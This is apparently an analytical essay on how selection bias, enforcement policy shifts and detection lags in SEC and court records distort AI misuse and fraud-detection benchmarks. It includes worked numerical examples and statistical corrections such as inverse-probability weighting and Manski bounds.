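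A trading suspension stops all trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days. In the fiscal year ending September 2026, the SEC (2026) suspended trading 13 times over suspected manipulation of shares in Asia-based companies. It reports these suspensions separately from its 348 enforcement actions. A suspension identifies the company but requires no finding about who moved its share price or how. An evaluator who builds items only from lawsuits will miss all 13 suspensions, though they contain very little to write an item from.

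Lawsuits against shell companies contain more detail, but often about false paperwork rather than fraud against investors. The SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026) announces 38 of them, all filed on 27 August 2026, against entities that had used the same kind of form as Wisdom Capital. Several defendants had connected to the SEC's filing system from internet addresses in other countries. The charges cover false statements on the form and failure to produce records on request, both of which the SEC could prove from its own files and an unanswered letter, without a foreign witness. This is a sensible way to shut down a front quickly, but a test item based on one of these complaints would ask a model to help falsify a form, when the evaluator would presumably rather know whether the model helps defraud investors.

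Some cases do reach the entities accused of taking the money. In October 2026, the SEC charged two foreign-operated entities over a $130 million fraud (Newsfile, *Two Entities Charged in $130 Million Fraud Scheme*, 2026). In November, it sued eight more, which had allegedly taken at least $37 million from over 1,500 investors in two years (Romero, *SEC sues eight fake advisor firms over $37m rotating crypto scheme*, 2026).

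So the American record does include foreign schemes, but they are easy to mistake for domestic ones. Many of the 38 defendants gave addresses in Colorado where they had no presence. The two entities in the October case were incorporated in Colorado, and Romero calls the eight in the November case "Colorado-based". An evaluator who checked for bias by sorting cases by the defendant's address would count nearly all of these as American. That check would overstate the domestic share of the record and miss the larger problem that the foreign cases contain less information.

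The SEC is trying to pursue cross-border fraud more effectively. *SEC Announces Formation of Cross-Border Task Force to Combat Fraud* (Newsfile, 2025) describes a unit that investigates market manipulation linked to foreign companies. The unit also pursues "gatekeepers", especially the auditors and underwriters who help such companies sell shares in the United States. Gatekeepers often have an American office or licence to lose, so they are easier to reach than the organisers. If the task force succeeds, the record will contain more foreign schemes, but it may describe many of them through cases about careless auditors.

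### What the SEC has stopped pursuing

The SEC filed 583 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, a fall of 40 percent in two years. Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen, partners at the law firm Sidley Austin, point out that the 2025 figure was already the lowest in at least 20 years. American securities offences probably did not fall that much over the same period.

A change of policy under Paul Atkins, who became chairman in 2025, explains most of this. In its results for that year, the SEC (2026) criticised its previous leadership for three groups of cases. The largest was 95 actions since fiscal 2022, with $2.3 billion in penalties, against firms that failed to keep records of business messages that employees sent on private phones and apps. The others were seven cases against crypto firms for not registering and six over who counts as a securities dealer. The new leadership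 said that none of these cases identified direct harm to investors. Davis Polk's *SEC announces enforcement results and priorities fiscal year 2025* lists the remaining priorities as fraud (especially against ordinary investors), market manipulation, insider trading and false disclosures that directly harm investors.

The SEC also dropped several crypto lawsuits, beginning in February 2025. This weakens one of the best arguments for building tests from enforcement records, which is that an official body has settled whether the conduct was illegal. A test item written in 2024 from one of those complaints now describes conduct that the agency no longer wants to pursue. The complaint may well still be online, with its text unchanged.

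Actions against public companies fell furthest. Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, summarises a study by Cornerstone Research and New York University that counts 56 such actions in fiscal 2025 and 16 in 2026. The previous low in the study's database, which goes back to fiscal 2010, was 37. For the first time, none of the year's actions involved the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. From 2017 to 2025, an average of 10 percent of actions a year had included such allegations. In February 2025 the White House had ordered the Justice Department to pause its own enforcement of the law. A benchmark built from the 2026 actions against public companies would therefore contain no foreign bribery cases, even though companies presumably still paid bribes.

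Policy affects what the documents contain as well as how many there are. Twelve of the 16 actions were administrative proceedings, and the SEC and the defendants resolved each of those on the day it began, so the public account of those 12 cases is a text that both sides had agreed on beforehand. No defendant admitted guilt in 2026, compared with an average of 21 a year between 2022 and 2025.

### The SEC's reply

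The SEC's leadership rejects the idea that fewer cases mean weaker enforcement. Atkins called enforcement actions and penalties important measures of activity, but "not the only or most telling measures" of success. The agency accused its previous leadership of bringing easy cases to "run up numbers". It also argued that fraud cases can take two or more years to produce results, which would mean that some of the missing cases will appear in later records. The law firm WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) adds that the SEC returned $731 million to harmed investors in fiscal 2026, nearly three times as much as the year before.

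Much of this is reasonable as a defence of the agency. A count of cases gives the same weight to a bank that failed to archive text messages as to a Ponzi scheme that ruined a thousand families. The change may even have improved the record for some purposes. Few people would ask a chatbot for help with that kind of record-keeping failure, so a misuse evaluation loses little when those cases disappear.

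The reply is less helpful to an evaluator who wants the record to resemble actual misconduct. Foreign bribery cases disappeared along with the technical ones, though nobody has argued that foreign bribery does no harm. The agency's record also still has the distortions that come with counting cases. WilmerHale notes that two sweeps over false adviser forms increased the number of investment-adviser cases in 2026. If each of the 38 nearly identical lawsuits filed on 27 August counts as a standalone action, they make up 16 percent of the year's 235 and would, on average, make up the same share of a random sample.

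### Two benchmarks from the same archive

Suppose two evaluators use the same method, but one uses the SEC's actions from fiscal year 2023 and the other uses those from 2025. Each takes a random sample of the year's actions, leaving out those against companies that merely failed to file their reports, and writes one test item per action. The table, from figures that Meharban and colleagues compiled, gives the number of actions and the share of the benchmark that each category would get on average.

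| Category | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Securities offerings | 167 (25.2%) | 90 (24.2%) |
| Broker-dealers | 140 (21.1%) | 65 (17.5%) |
| Investment advisers and funds | 139 (21.0%) | 99 (26.6%) |
| Company reporting, audit and accounting | 107 (16.1%) | 47 (12.6%) |
| Insider trading | 32 (4.8%) | 32 (8.6%) |
| Market manipulation | 24 (3.6%) | 16 (4.3%) |
| Foreign bribery | 11 (1.7%) | 6 (1.6%) |
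| Other | 43 (6.5%) | 17 (4.6%) |

The SEC filed 32 insider-trading actions in each year, but insider trading's share of the benchmark nearly doubles because the agency filed far fewer cases of other kinds. The two evaluators would end up with different tests even if people committed the same offences in both years and the SEC pursued insider trading just as hard.

The differences in the table are moderate, partly because fiscal 2025 spans both administrations. The law firm Foley reports that the SEC filed more than half of that year's actions before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The mix of cases varies more over shorter periods. *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture Of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (Huffman, Jindra and Johannesson, 2026) estimates that insider trading made up 5 percent of actions from fiscal 2018 to 2025, but 22 percent between April and June 2026. The later figure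 represents only about 13 of 60 actions, so a few more or fewer would change it considerably. Suppose a model gives usable help with 40 percent of insider-trading items and 10 percent of all others. Its assistance rate would be 11.5 percent on a benchmark with the earlier mix and 16.6 percent with the later one. A developer who compared the two results could easily conclude that the model had become less safe.

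Another agency's records may show the opposite trend. The SEC's actions against broker-dealers fell from 98 in fiscal 2024 to 65 in fiscal 2025. State regulators, who police many of the same firms, brought 143 actions naming broker-dealers in 2025, up 66 percent from 2024. At least one of these trends must be a poor guide to how much broker-dealers were misbehaving, and probably both are.

An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by fixing the number of items per category in advance, as in FinRedTeamBench. A fixed number doesn't help when a category has no cases to draw on, such as foreign bribery in 2026, or when the agency changes the kind of case it selects within a category.

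### Investigations that nobody hears about

In fiscal 2025 the SEC closed 1,095 matters without action, about 3.6 for every standalone action it filed. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) says this was the first time the SEC had disclosed how many matters it closed this way. Some of those investigations will have cleared innocent people, and others will have failed for lack of proof or because the new leadership did not want the case. The SEC did not say how many of each there were, and there are no figures for earlier years to show whether 1,095 is unusually high.

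The best evidence on what happens in such investigations comes from Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues (2019), in *Undisclosed SEC Investigations*. They used freedom-of-information requests to obtain a list of 12,861 formal investigations that the SEC closed between January 2000 and August 2017. They set aside cases about securities trading and matched 3,948 investigations to companies listed on the main American exchanges. In an average year, 10 percent of listed companies were under investigation, whereas studies of enforcement actions usually find them in fewer than 1 percent of company-years.

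Those percentages exaggerate the gap because an investigation lasts three years on average and is counted in each of them. Counting each investigation once is fairer, and gives 3,948 investigations over 87,122 company-years, or about 4.5 per 100. Enforcement actions number fewer than one per 100 company-years, which suggests that at least three quarters of investigations end with nothing in the enforcement record. The two rates come from different studies, so the true proportion could differ somewhat.

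American law does not require companies to disclose an investigation, and only 19 percent did so within ten trading days of its start. By the end, 44 percent of investigations had become public.

Many of the SEC's investigations involved struggling companies, not healthy ones with a paperwork problem. A year after the SEC opened a case, the typical company's shares had fallen 5.7 percent behind the market, and after two years they were 9.4 percent behind. The share price hardly moved on the day the case was opened, which fits with investors not knowing about it. This doesn't show that the companies had broken the law, since a struggling company may attract attention for other reasons.

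Blackburne and colleagues also found that at companies where the investigation ended very badly, for example with a correction of fraudulent accounts, senior executives sold unusually many shares just after it began. These sales may be a separate offence. They are hard for outsiders to spot because the start of an investigation, unlike a merger announcement, is secret. The SEC knows the date, and Blackburne and colleagues urge regulators to watch trading during investigations.

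The SEC also selects its targets unevenly. The largest tenth of companies accounted for 20 percent of the company-years under investigation and the smallest tenth for 6 percent, with the share rising steadily with size. The industry mix of investigated companies was similar to that of listed companies in general, except that finance made up 20 percent of companies but only 15 percent of investigations. The SEC refused to provide the subject or outcome of each case, so outsiders can't tell which types of scheme it tends to drop.

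For accounting fraud, at least, *The road not taken* describes how the selection works. One SEC division reads companies' filings for symptoms of misreporting, and a second then looks for harder evidence, such as documents and testimony. The SEC's accounting releases reflect both steps. The first division will miss false accounts that look normal on paper, and the second will learn of them only through a whistleblower or its own surveillance.

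### From conduct to judgment

Cases that reach the public do so late, and the delay depends mostly on whether anyone contests them. The RTI Surgical case in the table comes from Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026), and the Enzolytics case from the firm's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for July 2026* (2026). The SEC (2026) announced the judgment against AI Financial Education Foundation, another supposed adviser with a false form.

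| Case | Conduct | Lawsuit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Financial Education Foundation: false form | July 2024 | November 2025 | Default judgment, June 2026 |
| Wisdom Capital: false form | December 2023 | August 2024 | Default judgment, August 2026 |
| Enzolytics: penny-stock fraud | Over several years | September 2024 | First two of 12 defendants settle, July 2026 |
| RTI Surgical: orders shipped early to meet sales targets | Before the lawsuit | 2022 | Judge decides most claims, August 2026 |
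| Stanford: Ponzi scheme | Suspected from 1997 | 2009 | Orders for $14.9 billion, fiscal 2025 |

The first two cases were about as simple as lawsuits get, since each involved a false form and a defendant who never replied. They still took 23 and 32 months from the false form to the judgment.

The delay in an ordinary case can be roughly estimated by adding the time before the SEC opens an investigation, the length of the investigation and the length of any litigation. The first period may be a few weeks or many years. In May 2026, for instance, the SEC charged 21 people over an alleged insider-trading scheme that had run for a decade. The investigation then takes about three years, the average found by Blackburne and colleagues. Litigation adds nothing if the parties settle on the first day. It had lasted about two years when the first Enzolytics defendants settled and about four when the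 judge ruled in the RTI Surgical case, while the court was still issuing orders in the Stanford case some 16 years after the SEC sued. Two to four years seems a reasonable allowance for an ordinary contested case. The conduct described should therefore be at least three years old in a settled order and at least five to seven years old in a contested judgment. These figures are only approximate because the three-year average includes investigations that came to nothing and leaves out trading cases.

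On this estimate, a settled order published at the end of 2026 typically concerns events from 2023 or earlier, and a contested judgment those from 2021 or earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so most current judgments must describe schemes planned without a chatbot. A fraud committed today with the help of a current AI model will probably not appear in a settled order before the end of 2029, or in a contested judgment before 2031. By then, developers will have replaced the model several times.

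For many offences the delay hardly matters. Disguising a bribe in 2019 posed much the same problem as it does now, so an old judgment can still supply a good test item. The delay matters more where AI has changed how people carry out the fraud. According to Stone, the FBI received 22,364 complaints about scams involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. That count includes only cases in which the victim noticed the AI. People may realise afterwards that a voice on the telephone was fake, but they have little chance of knowing that a language model wrote the messages they received.

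The delay also makes the record understate any scheme type that is growing. If offences of a type grow by a fraction g each year and cases take L years to appear, then, with everything else constant, the newest cases reflect

current level ÷ (1 + g)^L

Complaints to the FBI about crypto investment fraud rose by 48 percent in 2025. If offences had grown at that rate for three years, cases coming out now about offences from three years ago would reflect about 31 percent of the current level (1 ÷ 1.48³). Actual growth will have been less regular, and some of the rise may reflect victims becoming more willing to complain.

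The obvious remedy of using only cases about recent conduct biases the sample towards offences that are quick to prove, and the bias grows the more recent the conduct has to be. If an evaluator in late 2026 accepts only conduct from 2025 onwards, the only cases available are those that took less than two years. The 38 lawsuits about false forms qualify because the SEC needed so little to bring them, but a complicated accounting fraud that began in the same month may not qualify until 2030.

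### Do bulletins arrive in time?

Regulators can issue a bulletin much sooner than a court can give judgment, because a bulletin requires no proof against a named person. In November 2024, for example, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warned American banks about fraud that uses deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, voices or documents. It had seen banks report more of this fraud since 2023. The warning came one to two years after that increase began, and it alerted evaluators to a type of scheme that had barely reached the courts.

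Other bulletins add much less. On 27 August 2026 the SEC's investor-education office published an alert about fake advisers. According to Opalesque (2026), the alert describes fraudsters who file a form as an "exempt reporting adviser", a status that does not involve registration with the SEC, and then use the filing to appear legitimate. The SEC alleged the same conduct in 38 lawsuits filed that day, and had accused Wisdom Capital of it two years earlier. An evaluator who took items from both the lawsuits and the alert might think that two sources had independently identified an important threat, when the alert is a summary of the lawsuits.

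A bulletin's sources therefore matter more than how quickly it came out. A bulletin based on victims' complaints or banks' reports can include schemes that no prosecutor has taken up, whereas one that accompanies a batch of lawsuits reflects the agency's choice of cases. Even complaints and reports will miss a scheme that looks like ordinary business to both the victim and the bank. A bulletin can also influence later reports. The deepfake warning listed signs for banks to look for and asked them to include a set phrase when they reported a case. Some of the later rise in such reports will come from banks that have read the warning, even if fraud has not increased.

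### When past cases decide where to look

That last effect can become a loop, in which an agency looks where it has found offences before, finds more there, and so keeps looking there. The clearest studies of this loop examine software used to decide where police patrol.

In *To Predict and Serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) ran a published version of a predictive policing program on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Using a national health survey, they estimated that drug users were spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police had recorded most drug crime in a few neighbourhoods that were largely non-white and poor. The program would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac then simulated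 extra patrols that led officers to record 20 percent more crime in the places they visited. As a result, the program rated crime in those places as even more likely.

Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues (2018) explained why this happens in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Their model is an urn of balls in two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the neighbourhood it stands for. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. When the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the mix of colours settles at a proportion that depends on luck in the early draws, rather than at an even split. Almost all the balls eventually end up one colour if that neighbourhood has slightly more crime.

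The same arithmetic applies to an agency that divides its investigators among scheme types in proportion to past cases. Suppose an inquiry into type A produces a case with probability a, and an inquiry into type B with probability b. Ignoring chance, the numbers of cases then grow together as

A's cases ÷ A's starting cases = (B's cases ÷ B's starting cases)^(a ÷ b)

Suppose both types start with 10 cases, and 30 percent of inquiries into A succeed, compared with 20 percent of those into B. By the time B has 100 cases, A has about 316, or 76 percent of the total. When B has 1,000, A has 10,000, or 91 percent. With equal numbers of inquiries into each type, A's share would have been 60 percent. A's higher success rate does not necessarily mean that A is more common, since A may be easier to prove.

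Parts of the SEC's current programme could work like this. The agency set up a Retail Fraud Working Group in July 2026 to generate cases about offering fraud, pump-and-dump schemes and other named kinds of misconduct. The group will presumably find some, and they will enter the record as evidence that these are the frauds to worry about. WilmerHale expects the SEC's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics to spot anomalies earlier. ("Super intelligence" is now the federal government's term for AI.) If the office's software learns from past cases, it will be best at finding similar ones. If the office searched for anything unusual, whether or not it resembled a past case, it could have the opposite effect.

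The comparison with police patrols has limits, because Oakland's records came largely from what officers found themselves, while the SEC's whistleblower programme received about 26,000 tips in fiscal 2026. Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by the public weaken the feedback loop without removing it. The SEC's tips may weaken it less than residents' calls to the police would, because the agency pays whistleblowers only if their tips lead to a successful case. Someone who knows about a type of misconduct that the SEC has stopped pursuing therefore has less reason to report it.

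A change of leadership can also break the feedback loop quickly. After 95 cases about unarchived messages, the SEC did not bring a 96th under Atkins, although a pure feedback model would predict more. The SEC's record is therefore less self-reinforcing than a patrol program's, but it is no more representative, because the new mix of cases reflects new enforcement choices.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that works well in their model of predictive policing. The more often police visit a neighbourhood, the less likely a crime they discover there is to be added to the data that guides future patrols, so the data comes to reflect the crime rate instead of the number of patrols. An evaluator could do the same with enforcement cases by giving less weight to the types of scheme that investigators searched for hardest. The evaluator would need to know how many staff hours went into each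 type, and enforcement agencies rarely publish those figures.

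## What does the selection do to an evaluation's results?

People use misuse evaluations to estimate how often a model helps, decide which of two models is safer, find the worst thing a model will help with, and see whether a new version has improved. A record with too few well-hidden schemes affects each of these uses differently.

Suppose offenders commit 1,000 simple frauds and 1,000 well-hidden ones in a year, and the authorities detect 30 percent of the simple ones and 5 percent of the well-hidden ones. The record then contains 300 simple cases and 50 well-hidden ones, so six sevenths of its cases are simple. An evaluator writes one test item per case and tests two hypothetical models on the items.

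| | Helps with simple schemes | Helps with well-hidden schemes | Assistance rate on the record | True assistance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2% | 30% | 6% | 16% |
| Model Y | 8% | 12% | 8.6% | 10% |

Model X helps with 6 of the 300 simple items and 15 of the 50 well-hidden ones, or 21 of 350 (6 percent). If people asked it for help with all 2,000 frauds, it would help with 20 simple and 300 well-hidden ones, or 16 percent. The evaluation therefore understates X's average rate of help by ten percentage points. The error for Model Y is only 1.4 points, because Y helps with the two types at similar rates.

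### Choosing the safer model

Model X looks safer than Model Y in the recorded cases, but its true rate is six points worse. The mix of cases in the record can reverse the ranking only because each model is safer than the other on one of the two types.

If s is the share of well-hidden schemes, X's rate minus Y's rate is 24s − 6 percentage points, so X is the worse model whenever that share is more than a quarter. Well-hidden schemes make up half of the offences but only a seventh of the record, so an evaluation built from the record would wrongly rank Y as the worse model.

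*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) derives a general condition for such reversals. The paper studies a slightly different problem, in which people change what they ask depending on the model they are using, but the same reasoning applies here. A reversal requires a shift in the mix of prompts large enough to outweigh the original gap between the models. Here the share of well-hidden schemes is 35.7 points too low in the record, and moving from simple to well-hidden schemes raises X's rate by 24 points more than Y's. Multiplying the two gives a swing of 8.6 points, more than enough to reverse the 2.6-point gap.

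Tests of general ability show that reversals also happen in practice, though mostly between similar models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly assembled 1,000-question tests using four sampling methods. The choice of method changed scores and reversed the order of some pairs of models, even when the overall leaderboard stayed broadly the same. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models on the questions least affected by differences between model families. In four of five benchmarks, the reversals beyond those expected by chance were concentrated among models whose scores had been very close.

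*ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese models, found that rankings moved much more when it changed the weights of different abilities, and notes that they would hardly move if the abilities were strongly correlated. Likewise, if models that refuse simple frauds also tend to refuse well-hidden ones, an evaluation built from a biased record should usually still rank them correctly. None of these three papers tested whether models help with fraud, so they don't establish how strong that correlation is.

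### Finding the worst case

A tester looking for a model's worst failure needs at least one item that exposes it. Model X's main weakness is with well-hidden schemes. If the tester draws 20 items at random from the record, there is a 42 percent chance that none is a well-hidden scheme that X helps with. Drawing the 20 items from all offences instead would reduce that chance to 4 percent.

This problem shrinks as the test grows, unlike the error in the average. With 100 items from the record, the chance of missing the weakness falls to about 1 percent. But if the authorities have never detected a type of scheme, it won't appear in the record, however many cases the test uses.

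### Tracking change

Suppose a developer replaces Model X with Model Y. The score on the record rises from 6 to 8.6 percent, so the new model seems less safe, although the true rate has fallen from 16 to 10 percent.

If the evaluator updates the test items with new cases, a change in enforcement, such as the SEC's growing share of insider-trading cases, can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Using the same items every year prevents this but preserves the original bias.

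That bias also affects what developers choose to fix. Eliminating all help with simple schemes would lower Model Y's score from 8.6 to 1.7 percent, but its true rate only from 10 to 6 percent. Eliminating all help with well-hidden schemes would lower the score only to 6.9 percent, but the true rate to 4 percent. A developer who trains the model to do well on the test will therefore tend to make the less useful change.

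### Giving rare cases more weight

Inverse-probability weighting can correct the average by weighting each recorded case by one divided by its detection probability. A recorded simple fraud then counts as 3.33 frauds, and a recorded well-hidden one counts as 20. Model X's 6 simple successes count as 20, and its 15 well-hidden successes count as 300. The total is 320 out of 2,000, which matches the true rate of 16 percent. The same calculation gives the correct 10 percent for Model Y.

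To correct an average for selection, an evaluator needs only the ratio of the detection probabilities. If simple schemes are six times as likely to be detected as well-hidden ones, the evaluator can give each well-hidden case six times the weight of a simple one. This helps because studies of hidden offending often disagree about the level of detection.

The ratio still has to come from outside the record. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, faced this difficulty with the SEC's accounting enforcement releases. The data rule out only detection probabilities so low that more than 100 percent of companies would have to be cheating, so they designed their method to make it easy to vary the assumptions and see how much the answer changes.

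The same check is easy here. Model X's estimated rate is 11 percent if the evaluator assumes a ratio of three instead of six, and 21 percent if the evaluator assumes 12. The ranking is less sensitive to the assumed ratio than the average is, since Model Y comes out safer at any ratio above two.

Weighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few cases. In a test with 60 simple and 10 well-hidden items, the 10 well-hidden ones carry half the weight. Changing the answer to one of them moves the estimate by five percentage points, compared with 1.4 in an unweighted test.

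Weighting cannot correct for schemes that nobody detects. Suppose there is a third type of scheme that is as common as each of the other two but is never detected, and Model X helps with half of it. X's true rate is then 27 percent, but the weighted estimate stays at 16 percent because the record has no cases of the third type to weight.

Researchers in other fields have the same problem. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) estimates how well other ways of matching reviewers to papers would have worked, even though the actual system could never have made some of those matches. It fills in the lowest and then the highest possible value for the unknown outcomes and reports the range. For Model X, this means using the weighted 16 percent for two thirds of offences and anything from 0 to 100 percent for the rest, which gives a range of 11 to 44 percent. *Off-policy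 evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) starts from the same kind of range and narrows it by assuming smoothness, meaning that similar cases have similar outcomes. An evaluator could assume, for instance, that a model is about as likely to help with an undetected scheme as with the most similar recorded scheme.

### Equal categories

Giving every category of crime the same number of items is simpler than weighting, but it leaves the bias within each category.

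Suppose that bribery and insider trading are equally common, and that half the cases of each are simple and half are well hidden. The authorities detect 30 percent of simple insider trading and 5 percent of well-hidden insider trading. For bribery, they detect 15 percent and 2.5 percent. The record then contains twice as many insider-trading cases as bribery cases. Using equal numbers of items from each category corrects that imbalance, but six sevenths of the cases in each category are still simple, so Model X scores 6 percent with or without the correction.

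Inverse-probability weighting has the same weakness if the weights apply to whole categories. It corrects the selection bias only if the caught and uncaught offences within each weighted group are alike in whatever affects the model's answer.

### How wrong could the measured rate be?

An evaluator who doesn't trust any estimate of how often each type of misuse is detected can still calculate the largest possible error. The economist Charles Manski developed the method for surveys with missing answers. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains how it works.

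The true rate is again (1 − m) × r + m × h, where m is the share of offences missing from the record, and r and h are the model's assistance rates on recorded and unrecorded offences. The evaluator can measure r but knows nothing about h, except that it lies between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

(1 − m) × r ≤ true rate ≤ (1 − m) × r + m

In the example, the record contains 350 of 2,000 offences, or 17.5 percent, so m is 0.825. Model X's rate on recorded offences is 0.06. The lower bound is 0.175 × 0.06, or about 1 percent, and the upper bound is 82.5 percentage points higher, at about 84 percent. Model Y's range is almost identical, so without further assumptions the evaluator can't say which model is safer.

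The width of the range always equals the missing share. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, stresses that a larger sample of the same kind does not narrow it. To narrow it, the researcher needs data with fewer missing cases or an assumption about the missing ones. The table shows how various assumptions would change the range for Model X.

| Assumption about unrecorded offences | Model X's true rate |
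|---|---|
| None | 1% to 84% |
| X helps with them at least as often as with recorded ones | 6% to 84% |
| X also helps with no more than 40% of them | 6% to 34% |
| Within each type they are like the recorded ones, and detection is six times as likely for simple schemes | 16% |
| They are like the recorded ones overall | 6% |

An evaluator who reports the raw score as an estimate for all offences implicitly makes the assumption in the last row, which statisticians call "missing at random". This assumption gives a precise answer, but the answer is wrong in this example because Model X would help with about 18 percent of the unrecorded offences. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that people have less reason to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

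Evaluators can also narrow the range by combining sources. In Manski's example, the records of three doctors give ranges of 40 to 70, 20 to 60 and 50 to 100 percent for the chance that a patient survives. If the true chance is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must lie in every range, which leaves only 50 to 60 percent. An evaluator could do this with archives from several countries, but only if the model's true assistance rate is the same for each country's offences, which is doubtful if people in those countries commit different kinds of fraud.

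Critics have long complained that such ranges are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case approach to surveys in 1954 and later played it down for this reason. Manski replies that a wide range honestly reflects what the data can show. Both points seem fair for a misuse evaluation. Nobody can choose a model from a range of "1 to 84 percent", but the range shows that most of the apparent precision of "6 percent" comes from an assumption.

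A further difficulty in applying the method to crime is that an evaluator has to estimate how many offences are missing, whereas a survey researcher knows how many people did not answer. The range itself is therefore uncertain. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose similar bounds for databases of AI accidents, which mostly contain highly visible events. Their range would widen with the share of unreported incidents, but they leave the empirical work to future research.

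### When uncaught frauds count as honest

Some benchmarks test whether a model can spot fraud rather than whether it will help commit it. Most of them need honest examples as well as fraudulent ones, and builders usually take the honest ones from companies that nobody has caught committing fraud. *Fighting Accounting Fraud Through Forensic Data Analytics* (2018) acknowledged that this did not guarantee its "non-fraudulent" companies were legitimate.

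Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *EDINET-Bench*, from Japanese companies' annual reports. To search 6,712 amended reports for fraud cases, they used a language model to pick out those whose stated reasons for the correction indicated fraud. They then checked all 668 hits by hand and found that fewer than 5 percent seemed unrelated to fraud. For the honest examples, they chose 700 companies at random, excluding those already identified as fraudulent. In describing this step, they mention no similar check.

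Nobody knows how many of those honest examples are really frauds. Dyck and colleagues estimate that a tenth of American companies commit fraud and that two thirds of those escape notice. If the same rates held in Japan, about 7 percent of the honest examples would be frauds, or 39 of the 555 left after processing errors.

An error of that size would not explain the models' weak results. Sugiura and colleagues measured how often a model rates a random fraudulent report as riskier than a random honest one, where guessing would give 0.5. The best language model, from 2024, scored 0.73, and a conventional statistical method scored 0.75. If 7 percent of the reports labeled honest were frauds that looked like the known ones, the conventional method would have scored about 0.77 with correct labels.

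The mislabelling could distort a comparison between two fraud detectors more. Suppose both wrongly flag 10 percent of truly honest reports and are equally good at finding the known frauds, but one also flags 60 percent of the 39 uncaught frauds and the other flags 10 percent. The benchmark would count these correct flags as false alarms, so the better detector would have a false-alarm rate of 13.5 percent and the worse one a rate of 10 percent.

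Evaluation builders can avoid relying on caught offenders for positive examples by creating errors themselves. *FinVerBench* (2026) inserts errors into real company filings and treats the unmodified filings as clean. The inserted errors are known to be errors, but the unmodified filings may still contain undetected fraud. Single, random errors are also easier to find than real fraud, according to the paper.

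A better approach is to treat uncaught firms as unlabelled rather than honest. Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) did this for Greek energy firms in *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Their model estimates how likely each firm without a confirmed fraud is to have committed one that auditors missed. The tax authority had already independently reinspected two of the six firms the model ranked as most suspicious, and found both non-compliant. It selected the other four for follow-up.

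When a third of frauds were hidden at random in their simulations, the model ranked firms well but estimated the hidden share at only 19 percent on average. Identifying which firms look suspicious is apparently easier than estimating how many frauds are hidden.

### AuditFraudBench has no clean cases

*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) includes no companies labelled honest, so it avoids errors in that label. It draws on SEC accounting enforcement releases about 84 companies and on those companies' filings. One task asks whether management correctly explained a change in profits, and another asks whether a passage from a filing is misleading. The explanation is wrong in all 34 items of the first task, and all 294 passages in the second are misleading.

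The benchmark therefore can't measure false alarms. A program that answered "misleading" to everything would get a perfect score on both tasks. On the first task, five of the eight models got every answer right, and the other three missed one item each. Liu and colleagues warn that classification scores can overstate a model's ability when the labels come from enforcement.

On the second task, the best of the same models recognised only 24.5 percent of the passages as misleading, and the others recognised between 4 and 10 percent. But some of these errors may be reasonable answers. In one item, the newspaper company Tribune reports that its revenue rose by 2 percent. The passage counts as misleading because the SEC later found that two of the company's newspapers had inflated their circulation figures. The passage doesn't mention this, so a model given only the passage could not detect it.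 The label depends on what investigators discovered afterwards, much as hindsight wording does in a misuse evaluation.

Adding honest filings would let Liu and colleagues measure false alarms, but they would then have to decide which filings are honest. If they chose filings at random from companies the SEC had never accused, they would have the same problem as EDINET-Bench.

### Are simple schemes the right target?

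A defender of evaluations built from enforcement and court records could reply that well-hidden schemes matter less than the example implies. Skilled offenders already know how to hide a fraud, or can pay someone who does, so a chatbot adds little to what they can do. Unskilled offenders have the most to gain from AI, and if they mostly attempt simple schemes, a record full of simple schemes is a good basis for a test.

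This argument has some merit, because a misuse evaluation should reflect the requests that could lead to extra harm, and these need not have the same mix as past offences. The true rate of 16 percent for Model X assumes the same mix. If nine out of ten of the relevant requests concern simple schemes, X's rate is 4.8 percent and Y's is 8.4 percent. The 6 percent estimated from the record would then be slightly too high for X, but the record would rank the two models correctly.

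The defence's weakness is its assumption that unskilled offenders will keep attempting simple schemes once they have AI. Hiding a fraud takes skill, and AI may supply some of it. In the theory from Guyton and colleagues, concealment is worth paying for only for people with a lot to lose. If AI cut its cost to a hundredth, it would be worth paying for by people with a hundredth as much at stake.

Selection could also make the record misleading about who benefits from AI. Suppose 1,000 people who would otherwise commit simple frauds ask Model X for help with a well-hidden one. It helps 300 of them, which cuts their risk of detection from 30 to 5 percent. The other 700 commit the simple fraud. The authorities then catch 15 of the people who had help and 210 of those who didn't. AI helped 30 percent of the offenders but fewer than 7 percent of those in the record, so a reader of the cases would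 conclude that unskilled offenders still commit simple frauds and seldom benefit much from AI.

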